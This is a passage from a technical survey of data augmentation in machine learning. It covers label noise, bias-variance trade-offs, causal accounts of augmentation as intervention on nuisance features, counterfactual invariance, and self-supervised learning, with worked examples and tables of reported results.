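They also give a condition for recognising when augmentation makes label noise worse, but no model can meet it. If the outputs lie between 0 and v, the condition requires one average distance between outputs to exceed another by at least 2v, but the two distances can differ by at most v.

Zheng and Teng ran no experiments and rely on a 2022 study by Pereira and colleagues. In that study, augmentation helped substantially even with 80% of the labels wrong, as long as the errors didn't depend on the individual image. When the errors did depend on the image, augmentation helped little and sometimes hurt. This fits the digit calculation. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, 80% noise leaves the correct label on 20% of a class's images and each wrong label on about 9%, so the correct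 label is still the most common. Errors that depend on the image can make a wrong label the most common for a particular kind of image.

### Correct labels and a worse model

An upside-down truck is still a truck, and so is a slightly blurred one. If correct labels were enough, flipping and blurring photographs should at worst do nothing. Geiping and colleagues tested models trained on 48,000 CINIC-10 photographs on three sets of pictures, with these exchange rates:

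| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Top-to-bottom flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | better than any amount of extra data |

A rate below 1 means that the augmentation did harm. The two collections contain the same kinds of object and differ slightly in how their makers processed the images. That difference was enough to make top-to-bottom flips harmful instead of helpful, and to make blur helpful. The last column comes from pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, and its entry for blur is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The rate also depends on the network. With ConvMixer, a different design, top-to-bottom flips had a rate of 0.48 even on CINIC-10.

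Rotation also lowers accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, although rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its label. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of linear regression without label noise in which adding correctly labelled, altered copies of the training data can raise the error on unaltered inputs while lowering it on altered ones.

### Trading bias for variance

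A defender of the invariance condition can reply that a mislabelled copy is still mislabelled even when training on it helps. Such copies help by reducing variance, the part of a model's error that depends on which training set happened to be drawn. But they also add bias, which is error that remains however much data one collects.

Linear regression shows how enforcing a false invariance can reduce error when data is scarce. Suppose there are 30 features and the noise has variance 1. Ordinary regression on N examples has an average excess error of 30/N. If augmentation forces the model to ignore 20 of the features, it has only 10 left to estimate, and this error falls to 10/N. Suppose also that those 20 features affect the answer slightly, so that ignoring them adds a fixed error of 0.1. With 50 examples, forcing the false invariance cuts the total excess error from 0.6 to 0.3. With 1,000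 examples, it raises the error from 0.03 to 0.11. The two methods have equal error at 200 examples.

The same reasoning applies to the minimum error that Wang and colleagues derive for invariant classifiers. A minimum of 10% is too high for someone with a million training digits, but with only 30 it may be lower than the error of any model that one could train without the false symmetry. "Necessarily detrimental" is therefore too strong a claim about overall accuracy.

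Geiping and colleagues' measurements show this pattern. TrivialAug, which picks at random from 14 changes of colour and geometry and adds flips and crops, helped a model trained on 50,000 photographs about as much as 100,000 extra photographs would have. As the training set grew, its advantage fell faster than that of any other augmentation they plotted. Left-to-right flips alone helped less at first but, according to the fitted curves, would keep helping up to about 350,000 photographs.

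The defender is right about very large datasets. If every added pair is correct and the model is flexible enough to fit them all, augmentation adds no bias, and with unlimited data the model still reaches the right answers on the original inputs. There is no such guarantee when added labels are wrong. But people mostly use augmentation because they have too little data, and an error that would matter with a million examples may be acceptable with a thousand.

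## Augmentation as a simulated intervention on nuisance features

Correctly labelled copies can still make a model worse, so checking that the label stays correct is not enough when choosing augmentations. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) propose a causal rule that augmentation should alter the features caused by the setting where the data were collected and preserve the features caused by the label. The rule is meant for models that must work in a new domain, such as a different country or hospital, where correlations in the training data may not hold.

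### Cows, camels and countries

Their introductory example is telling cows from camels in photographs. The country in which someone takes a photograph influences both the landscape and the animal, as a photographer in Switzerland is more likely to find a cow in a green pasture than a camel or a desert. The graph behind this has four parts:

- A hidden confounder c (the country) causes both the domain d (the landscape) and the label y (the animal).
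- The domain causes the features h_d, such as the colours and textures of the ground.
- The label causes the features h_y, such as the animal's shape.
- A function f produces the photograph from both: x = f(h_d, h_y).

The retinal photographs fit the same graph, with the district as c and the room lighting as d. As with the lighting there, a model will probably learn to use h_d as well as h_y. (The graph is anti-causal. When the input causes the outcome, the argument has to take another form.)

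An intervention on the landscape would remove the association, so that p(y | do(d)) = p(y) and a desert would no longer be evidence of a camel. But Ilse and colleagues point out that this would mean physically moving a cow to a desert. Intervening on h_d instead, by carrying sand to a pasture, is no easier. They propose editing existing photographs to resemble those that such an intervention would have produced.

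The edits are random, which makes each one a noise intervention, written do(h_d = ξ), where ξ is a random value. A random change doesn't require an estimate of the ground's present colour, whereas giving the ground the same colour in every picture would. Ilse and colleagues use this difference to explain why random colour changes worked better than converting every image to a standard colour in a 2019 comparison by Tellez and colleagues on tissue images from nine laboratories. Each edited copy is a counterfactual version of one photograph. With many random copies of each, the data as a whole resemble a population in which someone has randomised h_d.

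### When an edit matches an intervention

For this to work, editing the finished picture must have the same effect as changing the feature before taking the picture:

aug( f(h_d, h_y) ) = f( do(h_d), h_y )

Ilse and colleagues call this condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. They show that it holds when the augmentations form a group that acts only on h_d. Let g be a member of the group, and suppose that g can act on images and on both kinds of feature. The argument needs two assumptions:

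- Transforming the features and then producing the image gives the same result as producing the image and then transforming it: g·f(h_d, h_y) = f(g·h_d, g·h_y).
- The transformation leaves the label's features alone: g·h_y = h_y.

If we define the augmentation as aug(x) = g·x and the intervention as do(h_d) = g·h_d, then

aug( f(h_d, h_y) ) = g·f(h_d, h_y) = f(g·h_d, g·h_y) = f(g·h_d, h_y) = f( do(h_d), h_y )

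For a handwritten digit, let h_d be the angle of the page and h_y the shape of the digit. Rotating a picture of a digit at 30 degrees by another 40 degrees gives the same picture as writing the digit at 70 degrees. The argument does not use an inverse, so it also applies to transformations that cannot be undone.

Either assumption can fail. Dimming a retinal photograph evenly doesn't reproduce the effect of taking it in a dark room. Ilse and colleagues observe that many common augmentations are simple group actions. A change of hue, for example, is a rotation of the colour wheel. But showing that an operation on pixels leaves h_y unchanged is much harder than showing that it forms a group. Shifting the hue of a whole photograph to turn the sand blue also turns the camel blue. If colour helps to distinguish camels from cows, the shift has altered the label's features too.

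The condition also doesn't guarantee that anyone can still read the label from the image. In the typeface where a 9 is an upside-down 6, f(6, 180°) and f(9, 0°) are the same image. Rotation changes only the angle, so the condition holds, and the rotated copies are fair samples from a world in which people write at every angle and nobody can tell a 6 from a 9.

### Weakening a false cue

Suppose that 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. A program replaces the background in a share q of the pictures, choosing grass or sand with equal probability. The background then agrees with the animal in a share

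0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q

of the pictures. This is 70% at q = 0.5, and it reaches 50%, where the background carries no information, only at q = 1. Partial augmentation weakens the false cue without removing it.

That can be enough to change a prediction. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels, and one image shows a camel on grass. The animal's shape alone favours "camel" by 4 to 1. In the original data, grass favours "cow" by 9 to 1, so a classifier that combines the two clues gives "cow" a probability of 69%. At q = 0.5, grass favours "cow" by only 7 to 3, and the probability falls to 37%. A blurrier camel, whose shape favours "camel" by only 2 to 1, would still be classified as a cow at q = 0.5.

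The 70% figure assumes that the classifier can't distinguish edited pictures from originals. If the editing leaves a visible outline around the animal, the classifier can learn to ignore the background when there is an outline and to rely on the background as much as before when there isn't. Real photographs have no such outline, so the augmentation would not help the classifier on them.

Ilse and colleagues tested partial augmentation on synthetic data. The domain and the label were each a list of five numbers, and both depended on a common cause. Random linear equations generated five nuisance features from the domain and five label features from the label. A linear regression had to predict the sum of the label's numbers from all ten features. For the test data, they drew the domain at random, so the nuisance features no longer predicted the label. The augmentation added noise between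 −10 and 10 to a chosen number of features, which leads the regression to give those features little weight.

Over 50 repetitions, adding noise to all five nuisance features reduced the error to that of a regression using only the label features. Adding noise to label features raised the error. But the error stayed below that of ordinary training as long as at least three nuisance features received noise, even when some label features did too. An augmentation that damages label features can therefore be worth using if it damages nuisance features more. The test favours augmentation, though, because the nuisance features' false association with the label disappears completely in the new data.

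### Choosing an augmentation by what it hides

Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations without identifying h_d. If an augmentation randomises h_d, it should be hard to tell which domain a picture came from. Their algorithm measures this:

1. Split the pictures from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. Apply one augmentation to the training set, train a classifier to predict the domain, and record its accuracy on the validation set. Repeat this for every augmentation on the list.
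3. Choose the augmentation with the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, and any others within its standard error.

Their list had ten entries: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and two kinds of flip. They then trained ordinary classifiers with the chosen augmentations and tested them on a domain left out of training. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. In Colored MNIST, the task is to say whether a digit is below 5. The digit's colour agrees with the label for 80% and 90% of the digits in the two training domains, but for only 10% in the test domain. In PACS, each of the four picture styles is a domain.

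| Dataset | Chosen augmentations | Ordinary training | With the chosen augmentations | With all ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | hue, shifting | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On Rotated MNIST, most of the gain came at the extreme angles. When the model was trained on the other three angles, accuracy on upright digits rose from 75.4% to 96.1%, while accuracy at 60 degrees rose only from 94.5% to 95.7%. On Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can't exceed 75% accuracy, and the 74.1% achieved is close to that limit. On PACS, accuracy rose most for sketches, where colour is no help, from 54.1% to 72.2%. Using all ten augmentations at once was worse than ordinary training on both Rotated MNIST and PACS.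 Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy h_y.

The selection algorithm clearly worked on Rotated MNIST, where domain accuracy was 64.7% with rotation and 88.8% with the next best augmentation. On the other two datasets, it had very little evidence for choosing between augmentations. On Colored MNIST, the domain classifier's accuracy was 50% under all ten augmentations, which is chance for two domains. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time from a single picture, because the colour matches the digit's true group for 65% of digits in one domain and 70% in the other.

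On PACS, the classifier recognised the domain 96% to 97% of the time whatever the augmentation, and rotation came within 0.13 percentage points of being selected. The colour changes improved accuracy but left the domain almost as recognisable as before. The PACS results are therefore weak evidence that the algorithm can find the augmentation that best hides the domain.

### How the results have aged

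The PACS figures come from AlexNet, a 2012 network. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare methods under equal conditions. Ordinary training reached 85.7% on PACS with a larger network and routine random crops, flips and colour changes. It also reached 98.0%, without any augmentation, on a version of Rotated MNIST with many more digits. They consider rotating the training digits "off-limits" on that benchmark, because the experimenter already knows that the domains differ by angle.

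PACS has since become too easy to separate good methods. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, scores 96.2% without any training on PACS, and the best method scores 97.6%. But on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the best accuracy in that paper is about 61%. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP depends on the variety of domains in its training data and generalises only weakly beyond them.

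Image generators can make edits that colour filters cannot, such as turning a photograph of an elephant into a painting of one. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) adopted the causal framework of Ilse and colleagues and made the edits with Stable Diffusion, which follows written instructions. They trained on one PACS style at a time and tested on the other three. Average accuracy rose from 62% to between 76% and 78%, while the best conventional augmentation reached 69%. Accuracy was still 76% when they generated no pictures in the test style.

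Pictures generated from text alone often worked better than edited ones. On PACS, even pictures retrieved from the generator's training data worked almost as well. Neither method starts from an original photograph, so there is no edit to compare with an intervention. Part of the benefit may come from the generator's large training data rather than from changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed.

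### Is upright posture a nuisance?

Random rotation drastically reduces accuracy on PACS. Ilse and colleagues explain that animals and people are usually upright, which a model trained without rotation can exploit. They conclude that "label-preserving" isn't a sufficient description of augmentation and that a causal description is necessary.

Ilse and colleagues are right that preserving the label isn't enough to justify an augmentation, but whether a causal rule does better depends on the rule. The camera's angle affects the picture but not the species, so it is a nuisance factor, and a rule that allows any change to nuisance factors would allow rotation. Ilse and colleagues' own rule allows changes only to features that the domain causes. Animals are upright in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches alike, so this rule gives no reason to rotate them.

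But posture doesn't fit h_y either. If every animal is upright, posture alone can't distinguish a horse from a giraffe, but it helps the model interpret other features. Similarly, a reader can't identify a digit just from knowing that every digit on the page is upright, but needs to know this to tell a 6 from a 9. A rotated horse doesn't look like a giraffe, so rotation probably hurts performance on PACS for a different reason, which doesn't require a confounder: the model has to learn every shape at every angle from fewer than 10,000 pictures, and gains nothing because the test pictures are upright too.

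Upright posture is therefore useful evidence when the model will see upright pictures. *CAppleNet* (2026), for example, locates the stem and base of apples under a fixed camera. Training with rotations of up to 15 degrees lowered its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 0.905 to 0.893, though this is a small difference from a single run. Relying on posture becomes a weakness where objects tip over. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks did worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual pose. Rotation during training helped with turns in the plane of the picture but not with turns in depth.

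The amount of rotation also matters. In *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2023), Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues applied to each PACS picture one operation chosen at random from 14, including rotation. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.6%. They rotated only about one picture in 14, whereas Ilse and colleagues rotated every picture by a random angle.

### What a domain classifier misses

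Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications there is usually no way to confirm that an augmentation has altered all of h_d and nothing else. It may miss part of h_d, alter h_y, or both.

The selection algorithm can't detect damage to h_y, because it never uses the label. Painting every picture black would reduce the domain classifier to guessing, so the algorithm would select it over every useful augmentation. Ilse and colleagues prevent this by using their own judgement to set the strengths before the algorithm runs, so that no augmentation destroys all the information in a picture.

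Milder damage can also improve an augmentation's score when label and domain are correlated. If 90% of the pictures from one country show cows and 90% of those from another show camels, a classifier could name the country correctly 90% of the time from the animal alone. Blurring the animal can therefore lower domain accuracy, but it also removes evidence that the final model needs.

An obvious fix is to prefer copies whose domain is hard to recognise but whose label is still easy to recognise. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried this on PACS. They scored a strong and a weak augmentation of each image and trained on the better one. Two versions of this combined score gave accuracies of 81.8% and 80.1%, below the 84.2% of ordinary training. They suggest that the two parts of the score are hard to balance because domains are much easier to recognise than objects. Scores based on a single classifier,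 for either the domain or the label, gave 86.1%.

### Domain features worth keeping

Even a perfect edit of h_d can remove useful information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, treating each camera as a domain. Whether the background has two trees or three is an accident of camera placement, but whether it shows a savanna or a rainforest is evidence about the species, since wild African elephants, for example, are very unlikely to appear in Guatemala. When the animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be needed to identify it.

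They therefore divide the domain's features into robust ones, which also predict the label in new domains, and spurious ones, which don't. A targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious features.

Their theory covers linear regression with unlimited data from each of D training domains. Let p be the number of domain-dependent features, and let B be the extra error in new domains, compared with the best possible model, from ignoring all of them. They prove three results:

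- If augmentation randomises every domain-dependent feature, the extra error is exactly B, however many domains there are.
- Without augmentation, it is at least B(1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p.
- With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly as log(D)/D once D is large enough compared with the number of robust features.

Suppose there are 5 robust and 500 spurious features, and the variance between domains is ten times the variance among examples within a domain. With 202 training domains, the extra error is at least 0.6B without augmentation and less than 0.06B with targeted augmentation.

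For the wildlife cameras, the targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from a camera that has also recorded that species. For recordings of birds, it pastes the call onto another recording from the same region. Gao and colleagues compared these with pasting onto any background at all. The scores are F1 averaged over species, in new domains:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Any background | Background from a suitable place |
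|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Bird calls | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Keeping the habitat added 1.8 points for the cameras and 4.1 for the birds, but pasting onto any background still beat ordinary training by more than four points on both. These results may differ from the theory because it assumes unlimited data. In simulations with fewer examples, randomising every domain-dependent feature also helped when there were few domains.

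On tissue images from different hospitals, randomly changing the stain colour gave 90.5% accuracy in detecting tumours, against 75.3% for the best alternative. The gains were smaller with a stronger starting model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, targeted augmentation raised its accuracy on the tissue images from 96.0% to 97.1% and its wildlife score from 43.5 to 45.5.

Ilse and colleagues want to remove associations that may not hold in a new domain, whereas Gao and colleagues want good average performance on new cameras drawn from the same range of places. For a camera in a Guatemalan zoo, habitat would be misleading evidence about whether an animal is an elephant, so pasting animals onto any background would be better training. The right choice depends on where people will use the model, which can't be determined from the training pictures.

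Targeted augmentation also requires someone to know which features are spurious. *Connect Later* (2024) gives a general method, which is to pick a feature that differs between the domains, estimate its distribution in the new one, and alter the training examples to match. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the process. It separates each image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, measures which patterns the model is most sensitive to, and mixes those most strongly with the corresponding patterns from an image in the new domain.

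D-GAP scored 36.8 on the wildlife cameras and 96.4% on the tissue images, but it uses unlabelled images from the new domain, which Gao and colleagues' method doesn't need. Sensitivity also doesn't reliably identify nuisance features, because a model may respond strongly to a pattern that shows the tumour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mixing may slightly alter the features that identify the class.

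## Counterfactual invariance, with and without labels

Targeted augmentation requires someone to name the spurious features. Once they have named one, such as the room light in the retinal clinics, we can specify how a model should treat it without mentioning augmentation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a common kind of test, in which a person changes an irrelevant part of an input and checks that the prediction stays the same. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review shouldn't change how positive a model judges the review to be.

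Let Z be the nuisance factor, and write X(z) for the input that would have arisen had Z been z and everything else stayed the same. A function g is counterfactually invariant to Z if

g(X(z)) = g(X(z′))  for all values z and z′

apart from cases with probability zero. The equation compares two versions of the same patient's photograph, although the camera took only one of them. This is a stronger requirement than giving the same average prediction in lit and dark rooms, which a model could manage by raising some patients' scores and lowering others'. Fairness researchers use the same condition, with race or sex as Z, and call it counterfactual fairness.

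### The part of the input that Z does not affect

In the brightness example, X := 100 + 30Z − 5Y + N₄, so switching off the light lowers a photograph's brightness by 30. Suppose the noise N₄ stays between −10 and 10. Brightness then lies between 85 and 110 with the light off and between 115 and 140 with it on. The rule "subtract 30 if the brightness is above 112" is counterfactually invariant and loses no information about the patient. It gives 88 for the patient whose photograph had a brightness of 118, and it would have given 88 had the light been off.

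If the noise can be much larger, the two ranges overlap, and a brightness of 118 could come from either room. An invariant function must then give the same output for x and x + 30 for every x, so it can depend only on the remainder when x is divided by 30. The remainder is 28 for 58, 88, 118 and 148 alike, so much of the information about the patient is lost.

Veitch and colleagues prove that if Z takes discrete values, such as on and off, there is a quantity W, computed from X, such that the invariant functions are exactly the functions of W. W is the part of X that Z does not affect. It need not be a feature that anyone would think to name, as the remainder shows.

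The rest of X responds to Z. Some of it may also depend on the label, and then it can be useful. In one of their examples, a model predicts the star rating of a film from a review, and Z is the film's genre. If Adam Sandler appears in good comedies but in bad films of other kinds, his name is evidence about the rating, but what it implies depends on the genre. They call an association purely spurious when nothing like this happens:

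Y is independent of X, given W and Z

Given W and Z, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The brightness example with small noise meets this condition because W and Z together determine X.

### Label preservation without a label

Wang and Veitch use the same notation to define label preservation. A transformation t is label-preserving if, for each X(z), there is a z′ such that

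t(X(z)) = X(z′)

For instance, if Z is the camera's angle, turning the picture by 30 degrees gives X(z + 30). The definition doesn't mention Y, but it relies on Z not being a cause of Y, so changing Z leaves the true label unchanged.

This definition is stricter than requiring a correct label in that the altered picture must be one that changing Z could have produced. An evenly dimmed retinal photograph fails this test, although its diagnosis is still correct. But the definition is more lenient in that the altered picture doesn't have to contain any evidence of the label.

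### What augmentation recovers

Wang and Veitch consider domains with a shared causal structure. Z affects the input but not the label, an unobserved common cause U links Z to the label, and only the distribution of U differs between domains. They prove that augmentation then finds the best counterfactually invariant predictor, meaning the one with the lowest loss on the original data, if the transformations

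- are label-preserving, and
- reach all values of Z, so that for any z and z′ some t turns X(z) into X(z′),

and if, in addition, either

- the model trains on augmented copies with the ordinary loss, and Z is purely spurious, or
- the model trains on the originals under hard consistency, which requires it to represent x and t(x) identically for every t.

Hard consistency requires a model to treat x and t(x) identically. For any two versions of an input, some t connects them, so a model that meets this constraint treats all versions identically and is therefore counterfactually invariant. Conversely, every t(x) is a version of x, so every counterfactually invariant model meets the constraint. Training under the constraint therefore picks the best counterfactually invariant model.

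For augmented copies, the argument has three steps:

1. Changing Z leaves Y alone, so with many random draws the pairs (t(X), Y) resemble a sample from a population with randomised Z.
2. In that population, Z carries no information about the label. Because Z is purely spurious, the rest of X adds nothing to W, so p(y | x) = p(y | w).
3. Minimising the usual loss gives a predictor based on p(y | w). It depends only on W, so it is invariant, and it is also the best invariant predictor for the original data, where W and Y have the same relationship.

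The proof assumes, for convenience, that all the original inputs share one value of Z. If they don't, the new value of Z must also be independent of the old one. Being able to reach every value isn't enough. Without independence, part of the association survives, as it did when the program replaced the background in only some of the cow and camel pictures. Hard consistency avoids this problem because it depends on which transformations the program can draw, not on how often it draws them.

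Wang and Veitch call ideal augmentation the "gold standard", but acknowledge that nobody can list every label-preserving transformation when Z is unknown. They also write that label-preserving augmentation won't hurt performance in new domains. That claim is too strong when data is limited, as random rotation reduced accuracy on PACS.

### Three causal structures

Neither argument depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. This matters because Wang and Veitch show that three families of causal graph fit their assumptions, and other methods have to know which one applies. In each family, a counterfactually invariant representation φ(X) satisfies a different independence:

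| Structure | Example | Same in every domain | Implied independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes W | Retinopathy from a photograph, in different clinics | The distribution of W for each label | φ(X) is independent of the domain, given the label |
| Confounded outcome: W causes the label, and so does U | Whether readers find a review helpful, for different types of product | The distribution of W | φ(X) is independent of the domain |
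| Confounded descendant: W causes the label, and U affects the label only through W | Disease from a set of medical tests, in different hospitals | The distribution of the label for each W | The label is independent of the domain, given φ(X) |

Several methods skip augmentation and train a model to satisfy one of these independences directly. Choosing the wrong one can make the model less accurate. In the two-district example, a perfect detector of retinopathy would flag 40% of northern patients and 10% of southern ones, so its output would depend on the district. A detector required to be independent of the district would flag the same share in both, and so would misjudge at least 300 of the 2,000 patients.

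Veitch and colleagues tested this on text, using a version of the result with a measured Z instead of the domain. In Amazon clothing reviews, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". The suffix was Z, and it agreed with the review's rating 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes gives the exact counterfactual. They then trained BERT, a language model, with a penalty on differences between its outputs for the two suffixes. The text was written to express the rating, so the problem is anti-causal and the penalty should compare reviews with the same rating. With that penalty, swapping suffixes changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews. The best result for a penalty that ignored the rating was 2.8%, and at high levels that penalty badly reduced accuracy.

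On unaltered reviews, they let Z be the sentiment and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. In the anti-causal task, predicting whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps. In the causal task, predicting how helpful readers would find a review, the label agreed with positive sentiment in 30% of the training data. A model trained with no penalty did worse than chance on test data where this share was 80%. The matching penalty made accuracy more stable, but reduced it somewhat on data like the training set.

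A perfectly invariant predictor may not work well in other domains. According to Wang and Veitch, it remains the best predictor in every domain for the confounded-descendant structure. In an anti-causal problem, its average loss can rise only if the label frequencies change. If the rate of disease rises from 25% to 40%, errors on ill patients count 1.6 times as much and errors on healthy patients 0.8 times, so the average loss rises by at most 60%. For a confounded outcome there is no general guarantee, because U affects the label directly and can change how the label depends on W. Veitch and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the effects of U and W add.

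### A photograph too dark to show the lesion

Suppose that a quarter of patients have a lesion that is clearly visible in a well-lit photograph, and that the camera's flash fails for one patient in five, ill or not, which leaves the photograph almost black. The flash is a nuisance factor because it affects the picture but doesn't cause the disease. A filter that blackens a well-lit photograph is label-preserving by Wang and Veitch's definition, because it produces the picture the camera would have taken without the flash.

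But the transformations can't reach all values of Z. An ill patient and a healthy one have the same black picture, but their well-lit pictures would differ. Any function gives the same output for both black pictures, so no function can recover both well-lit pictures. An image generator could add a lesion or a healthy retina, but the result would be a guess.

Hard consistency makes matters worse. It needs only the step from light to dark, since requiring the same output for x and t(x) works in both directions. The picture with a lesion must get the same output as the black one, and so must the healthy picture, which leaves only predictors that give every patient the same probability. Here is how that compares with two other predictors:

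| What the predictor uses | Lesion visible | Well lit, no lesion | Black | Average loss (−log p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and brightness | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0.11 |
| Lesion only | 100% | 6% | 6% | 0.19 |
| Only what the flash doesn't affect | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.56 |

The best predictor uses brightness to determine how much weight to give the absence of a visible lesion, even though brightness alone carries no information about who is ill. A predictor that ignores brightness can't distinguish a healthy retina from a failed photograph, so it gives both a probability of about 6%, which is too high for the healthy retina and far too low for the failed photograph.

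Veitch and colleagues use a formal version of this case, X = AND(Y, Z), in which the input is 1 only if Y and Z are both 1. The best invariant predictor is a constant, and a rule that responds to X = 1 always does better than it. They prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss over the domains they consider if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. The black photograph example fails the first condition because, given that the flash worked, the picture shows directly whether the patient is ill, while W contains nothing.

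Ordinary training on augmented copies works much better, although this case falls outside the theorem. Suppose all the flash failures happen in the northern district, where 40% of patients are ill. Of the 400 black photographs, 160 are then from ill patients, and a model trained on the originals would learn to give a black picture a 40% chance of disease. Adding a blackened copy of all 2,000 photographs brings the number of black pictures to 2,400, of which 660, or 27.5%, are from ill patients. This mostly removes the association with the district, and the model can still detect lesions in well-lit pictures.

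This is because the first step of the proof needs only that Z doesn't cause Y. Even without pure spuriousness, the copies can match a population with randomised Z. The best predictor for that population can use a lesion when one is visible. This predictor isn't counterfactually invariant, but it is the better choice for a clinic.

### Choosing augmentations before there is a task

In self-supervised learning, people choose the augmentations before they have any labels, and often before they know what the model is for. Contrastive learning, a common method, makes two altered copies of each image and passes them through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. It trains the encoder to produce similar representations for copies of the same image and different ones for different images. Later, someone trains a small classifier on the representations,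 using the task's labels.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, ask what such an encoder learns. They assume that a function f produces each image from two groups of hidden variables, x = f(c, s). Content, c, is whatever the augmentation always leaves unchanged, and style, s, is whatever it may change. Content may influence style, but not the other way round. The altered copy is then a counterfactual, the image that the same content would have produced with a different style. If style is Z, content plays the part of W.

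Their main theorem concerns an encoder g that minimises

𝔼‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the altered copy. The first term pulls the two representations together. H is the entropy, which is larger the more evenly the outputs spread over the available range, and subtracting it stops the encoder from giving every image the same representation. They prove that g(x) contains all the information about content and none besides, under these assumptions:

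- f is smooth and invertible, so that an image determines its content and style exactly.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, though not necessarily by itself, and can move to any value close to its current one.
- The representation has as many numbers as there are content variables.

Suppose there is a single content variable. Ranking all images by content and giving each its percentile spreads the outputs evenly, which gives the highest possible entropy, and the percentile doesn't change when the style does. So the best possible score requires both maximum entropy and identical outputs for the two copies. If the output depended on style anywhere, some style changes would alter it and the first term would be above zero. The output can therefore depend only on content, and it must keep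 all of the content to reach maximum entropy.

The black photograph violates the first assumption, because a black image doesn't determine whether there is a lesion. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to augmentations that destroy evidence.

On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the representation explained between 98% and 100% of the variation in content. It should explain none of the variation in style when content and style are independent. In three such settings it explained 7%, 6% and 37%. The 37% came from data whose style variables were correlated with one another, and it means that the encoder had kept some style. When style depended on content, the figure rose to 80%, but part of that is expected because content then helps to predict style.

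### When the encoder takes a shortcut

von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and hares, with known colours, positions and lighting. They compared ordinary image augmentations with rendering the same scene again after changing some of its settings, which is a true change of style. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier in naming the object from the representation, and the share of variation in background colour that the representation explains:

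| How the copies were made | Object named correctly | Background colour explained |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 1% |
| Small crops | 14% | 100% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 2% |
| Rendered again with new colours | 100% | 0% |
| Rendered again with new positions | 100% | 97% |

None of these changes affects the kind of object shown, so the kind of object should count as content in every row. With small crops alone, however, the classifier did no better than guessing among the seven kinds. Two crops of one picture nearly always share a background colour, and the encoder had learned to match them by colour and ignore the object. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut.

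This is evidence against relying on the theorem's claim that the encoder keeps all the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that image augmentations also create pictures outside the original range and change several hidden variables together, which may break the theorem's assumptions. The augmentation again had to disrupt the easier cues as well as preserve the label.

### One task that contains all the others

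Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, make stronger assumptions: content and style produce the image, they are independent, and only content matters for later tasks. The independence assumption, which von Kügelgen and colleagues don't need, fails if cows usually stand on grass, for example.

Without labels, Mitrovic and colleagues train the encoder to recognise each individual image i among the others. They require the resulting probabilities to be the same under any two augmentations a and a′, which they treat as interventions on style:

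p(i | f(X), do(a)) = p(i | f(X), do(a′))

Recognising individual images is the most detailed task possible, in the sense that any grouping of the images into classes is a coarser version of it. The probability of "cat" is the sum of the probabilities of all the cat images:

p(cat | f(X)) = Σ p(i | f(X)), summed over the cats

If style doesn't change any term in the sum, it can't change the total, so they prove that a representation invariant for the detailed task is also invariant for every coarser one. Invariance alone doesn't make a representation useful, because an encoder that gives all images the same representation is also invariant. The encoder must also recognise individual images well, so their method, ReLIC, combines the usual contrastive loss with a penalty for differing probabilities.

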